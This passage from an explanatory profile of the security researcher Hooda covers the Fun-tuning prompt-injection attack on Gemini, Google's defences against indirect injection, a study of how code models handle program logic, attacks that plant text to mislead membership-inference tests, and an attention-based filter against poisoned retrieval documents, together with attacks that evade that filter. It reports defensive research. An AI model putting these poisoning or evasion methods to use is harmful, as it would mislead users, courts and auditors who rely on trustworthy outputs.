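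Developers complained on Google's forum. In the thread *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*, one reported that models users had already fine-tuned still appeared in their lists but no longer worked. Google directs such customers to Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, which still offers fine-tuning. In the thread *Gemini API fine-tuning disabled?*, a user named Cristobal was put off by other users' comments about Vertex AI's billing.

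The exact attack in the paper is obsolete because customers can no longer use that service to fine-tune either of the models it used. Google has since released several generations of models, the latest of which Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026.

It is unclear whether the principle still works elsewhere. An independent software library's documentation, HexDocs' *Model Fine-Tuning Guide*, lists three Gemini 2.5 models that customers can fine-tune on Vertex AI. The Fun-tuning experiments did not cover that platform, and when the researchers tried to check Vertex AI's limits again in April 2025, authorization errors stopped them. The conference's reviewers also noted that the paper demonstrated the attack on only one service.

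### Defending Gemini since 2025

Google was already running its own automated attacks on Gemini when the Fun-tuning paper came out. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, from January 2025, describes a method in which one model proposes injections and the targeted Gemini system returns a probability score for each. Google's testers thus had direct access to the kind of information that Fun-tuning obtained from outside. They also set a harder task, in which an injection had to extract sensitive details from conversations the attacker had never seen.

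The most detailed results come from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a May 2025 report from Google DeepMind. It cites Labunets and colleagues on how an outsider might approximate a model's loss. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of injections to teach it to ignore them, and the success rate of attacks fell by about 47% on average. The improvement was largest for attacks that use random-looking text. This is encouraging for defending against Fun-tuning, whose additions also look random, but results on similar attacks don't show how well Fun-tuning itself would work. One attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model.

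An average is not very informative here because an attacker can choose the method that works best. The same was true of attacks on stateful defences. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged in the same month that no model is completely immune, and said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Google has therefore put other defences around the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, from June 2025, describes five of them for Gemini in its apps. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google collects new examples from human testers, automated attacks and outside researchers, whom it pays for their discoveries. It then generates variants of each example and uses them to retrain its detectors and Gemini itself.

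Some of the protections Gavish lists do not depend on the model's judgement. The assistant may have to ask the user before it acts, and fixed rules limit which tools it can use in sequence. In the email example, even if the model followed the stranger's message, it would still need the user's permission to forward the bank statements. This protection works equally well against handwritten injections, random changes and text optimised with a loss, provided the user reads the request before agreeing to it. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders cannot compare the current system with the one Labunets and colleagues tested.

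In June 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that outside researchers had found another prompt injection, which reached Gemini through notifications on Android phones.

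## Google internships, last doctoral papers and Google DeepMind (2022–2026)

During the doctorate, Hooda interned three times, once at Amazon and twice at Google. The first Google internship led to a paper on how well language models follow the logic of computer programs. In the last papers from Wisconsin, Hooda returned to attacks, this time on the texts that models learn from or search for information.

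### Internships at Amazon and Google

From June to September 2022, Hooda interned under Ali Torkamani at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Hooda's home page, the internship was in a security analytics team and focused on intrusion detection. Hooda worked on a more efficient way to train graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them. In a company's network, the items might be computers and accounts, and an intruder might show up as an unusual pattern of links.

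A graph like this can have a billion items, and if the model needs a list of 128 four-byte numbers for each, the lists take up 512 gigabytes. According to Hooda's CV from the doctoral years, the project used residual quantization to save memory. It replaces each list with the closest entry in a small shared table, then approximates the remaining difference with an entry from another table. Two tables of 256 entries each give 65,536 combinations, so small tables can still approximate the lists closely. The CV mentions savings in memory and computation on ogbn-papers100M, a public graph of about 111 million research papers, but gives no figures. Neither of Hooda's CVs lists a paper from the project.

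Hooda's first Google internship ran from July to November 2023, under Mihai Christodorescu and Miltiadis Allamanis. Hooda gave both talks to Google's AI Red Team during these months. In the second internship, from September to December 2024, Hooda worked on models that obfuscate source code (make it hard to read without changing what it does) and on models that reverse the process. The work used constrained decoding, which restricts a model's choice of each next word so that the output follows fixed rules. A later CV lists the two internships as one entry and describes only the 2023 project. The Fun-tuning team reported its attack to Google on 18 November 2024, during the second internship.

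### Do code models follow the logic of a program?

The paper from the first internship, *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024), appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, with Hooda as first author. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues changed one feature of a working program at a time and checked whether a model could still complete it.

One of their examples is a program that finds the path down a triangle of numbers with the largest sum. At each step it compares two numbers and adds the larger one. In simplified form, the step looks like this:

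```
if left > right:
    total = total + left
else:
    total = total + right
```

The model receives the program up to the end of the first line and has to write the rest. The researchers then reversed the comparison, changing the line to `if left <= right:`. The program can still work, but only if `right` now comes first. StarCoder, an open model for writing code, completed the original correctly. After the reversal it wrote the same lines, so the program would add the smaller number.

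The other changes should not have affected the model's ability to finish the program. In one, the researchers swapped two statements whose order makes no difference. In another, they found variables that a program reuses for a second value, and gave that second value a new name. A completion that reverts to the old name gets the wrong value. They also renamed variables throughout, either with random five-letter strings or by shuffling the existing names.

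For each program, the researchers ran the model's completion against the problem's own tests, before and after the change. The effect of a change is

effect = average of |result after the change − result before it|,

where a result is 1 if the completion passes every test and 0 if it fails any. They left out problems that the model failed both times. The ten models were StarCoder and versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama and Google's PaLM 2. The table gives the range across all ten.

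| Change | Effect on basic exercises | Effect on contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse an if condition | 16–25% | 26–33% |
| Swap two independent statements | 5–13% | 5–13% |
| Rename a variable's second use | 5–22% | 18–34% |
| Rename variables at random | 12–25% | 13–29% |
| Shuffle variable names | 15–29% | 16–25% |

These percentages count any change in the result, including cases where the model gets a program right only after it is altered, so they are not quite drops in accuracy, although the paper's conclusion describes them that way. Chance may also affect them, because the paper describes the models' answers as deterministic but also mentions averaging over ten completions per problem. If those completions varied, a model that solves a problem half the time would show an effect of about 18 points even between two identical programs. The swapped statements are a useful check,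 because their effect was never above 14%. Reversing a condition on contest problems had at least twice the effect for every model, so chance is unlikely to explain that result.

Hooda and colleagues observe that larger models generally did better, but not on contest problems with reversed conditions. Random names had an effect of 17% on the largest Llama 2 and 29% on the smallest, while reversed conditions affected the two almost equally (29% and 30%). At the larger sizes, Code Llama, which Meta trained further on code, did no better than Llama 2 with reversed conditions.

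StarCoder's training data may explain this, since > appears there 3.8 times as often as <=. Replacing > with <= lowered the share of correct completions by 16.9 points, while the opposite replacement lowered it by only 1.5. The researchers found the same pattern in the other two pairs of signs they compared. This is consistent with a model that relies on familiar patterns, but three pairs in one model are limited evidence. The study also did not test human programmers, who would be slowed down by random variable names too. All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, and coding models have improved greatly since, so the percentages describe only that generation.

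*PolicyLR*, a workshop paper by Hooda, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), used language models to turn privacy policies into sets of true-or-false statements, such as "the company keeps user data for one year". A program can then check these statements against a law or another policy. The system had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88 when compared with the judgements of a volunteer project that annotates privacy policies.

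### Was this text in the training data?

A membership inference test tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most tests rely on loss, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text it was trained on. The test labels a text a member if its score passes a threshold. An author might use such a test in a copyright suit against an AI company, and a company might use one to show an auditor that its training data covered a minority group. Training on someone's medical record would be a privacy problem even if the record had been reworded, so some researchers now count close variants of a text as members too.

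In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) show that an outsider can make these tests give the wrong answer. Hooda and Neal Mangaokar are joint first authors of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. In their scenario, an honest company trains a model on internet text, where anyone can plant a page. The outsider plants text to mislead the test, and the model itself may behave normally.

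The attack uses the gap between the formal definition of a member and what the model learns. Suppose a text counts as a member if the training data contains any seven consecutive words from it. Someone could copy a novel's opening and replace every seventh word. The opening would still not be a member, because the copy shares no run of seven words with it. But a model trained on the copy would learn most of the opening, so the test would be likely to flag it, and an author could then bring a baseless lawsuit. The reverse also works. Training on a passage that shares just seven consecutive words with the target and is otherwise unrelated makes the target a member by definition, but teaches the model almost nothing about it.

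The researchers' program automates this by changing one word at a time until the text crosses the line. They also prove that

advantage under attack ≤ δ − advantage on clean data.

The advantage is how much higher the test scores a text, on average, when it is a member than when it is not. δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the ones they replace. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero, and a test that scores members 0.2 higher on clean data will score them at least 0.2 lower under attack, so the larger a test's advantage on clean data, the more negative it must be under attack. The theorem doesn't establish that good imitations exist, so experiments have to test that.

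The researchers mixed 500 target texts into 100,000 background passages, held back another 500, and trained Pythia, an open language model, further on the result. They report AUC, the probability that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the seven-word definition and texts containing personal details, the attack lowered the AUC of the best of five tests from 0.647 to 0.089, so that test ranked members below non-members about nine times in ten. Across four definitions of membership, five tests and two datasets, the attack pushed the AUC below 0.5 in 39 of 40 cases. A related method that pools evidence over a whole dataset also failed. Its p-value for texts in the training data, which should be small, rose from 0.007 to 0.999.

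Even without an attack, however, the tests' AUCs ranged from 0.512 to 0.647, too weak to settle a lawsuit. The paper adds that someone can choose the direction of the error. A court could allow for the planted texts if it knew about them, but it would have no obvious way to find out.

False accusation looks like the more realistic of the two errors because it only requires adding text to the training data, with ten additions per target in the experiments. Hiding a real member requires replacing the matching text, and someone who can only add pages to the internet cannot remove existing copies. But Mangaokar and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset, so it remained unclear whether ten pages would have a similar effect among the billions in a large model's original training data.

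### Poisoned documents

Many AI systems search for documents and answer from what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can plant a document containing false information or a prompt injection, and earlier researchers had found that one bad passage among ten could control the answer. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) argue that a passage with this much influence is easy to spot. If nine passages support one answer and the model gives another, the tenth must have had unusual influence. Choudhary, a Wisconsin doctoral student who works with Jha, led the paper, and Hooda is the third of its five authors.

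They estimate influence from attention weights, numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly each word of the answer draws on each word of the input. A filter adds up the attention that each passage receives, converts it into a percentage of the total, and calculates the variance of these percentages. If the variance exceeds 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest share and checks again, up to a fixed number of removals. For example, if one passage gets 28% of the attention and nine others get 8% each, the variance is 36 and the filter removes the first passage. If the first gets 22% and the others share the rest equally, the variance is 16 and the filter keeps it.

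In the most extreme case, hidden instructions in one of ten passages made Llama 2 give the attacker's answer to 88.2% of a set of news questions. With the filter, this fell to between 1.6% and 5%, depending on the setting, and the share of correct answers rose from 5.8% to about 60%, close to the model's score with no attack. The filter helped less on another set of questions, where a small DeepSeek model still gave the attacker's answer at least 19% of the time, down from 33%. The filter also removes some harmless passages, which lowered accuracy by an average of 4 to 6 points when there was no attack.

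Choudhary and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence, which many developers of defences in this field do not do. These attacks spread the model's attention more evenly and succeeded up to 35% of the time. They required full access to the model and the other passages, and up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of computing per question, so the researchers regard them as a limit rather than a practical threat. That view was optimistic, because *InceptionRAG* (2026) presents a newer attack that succeeded 72.3% of the time against an attention-based defence on one set of questions, where older attacks reached at most 16.7%.

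The filter also relies on the assumptions that poisoned passages are a minority and that at least two unpoisoned passages contain the right answer. If only one does, that passage may receive the most attention, and the filter may remove it. The defence is therefore poorly suited to questions about obscure facts that have only one reliable source.

### Doctorate and Google DeepMind

Hooda defended a doctoral dissertation, *Robustness of Multi-Component Machine Learning Systems*, on 21 April 2025. The committee included Jha, Fawaz, Fernandes and Rahul Chatterjee, who co-wrote the rolling-shutter paper.

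The following month, Hooda became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. As of February 2026, Hooda's home page described the job as post-training work to improve how well Gemini follows instructions. In July 2026, the alumni list of MadS&P, Wisconsin's security and privacy research group, still gave Google DeepMind as Hooda's employer. The attention paper appeared at ICML in 2026, but Hooda did that research at Wisconsin. As of July 2026, ML Anthology's publication list, *Hooda, Ashish*, had nothing later than the membership paper, and none of its papers describes Gemini's post-training.

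A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers then use example answers and ratings of the model's own answers to turn it into a usable assistant. The effects of post-training can be hard to control. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, found that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the training data is often a surprisingly poor way to prevent it.

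Instruction following means doing what a request specifies, including its restrictions. A model asked for a three-sentence summary without names fails if it writes four sentences, even good ones. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) note in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* that long inputs make this harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro could already accept two million tokens (pieces of words) at once.

The job also relates to Hooda's security research. Training a model simply to obey instructions more closely could make it more vulnerable to prompt injection, if the Fun-tuning team was right about why Gemini 2.0 Flash was so easy to hijack.
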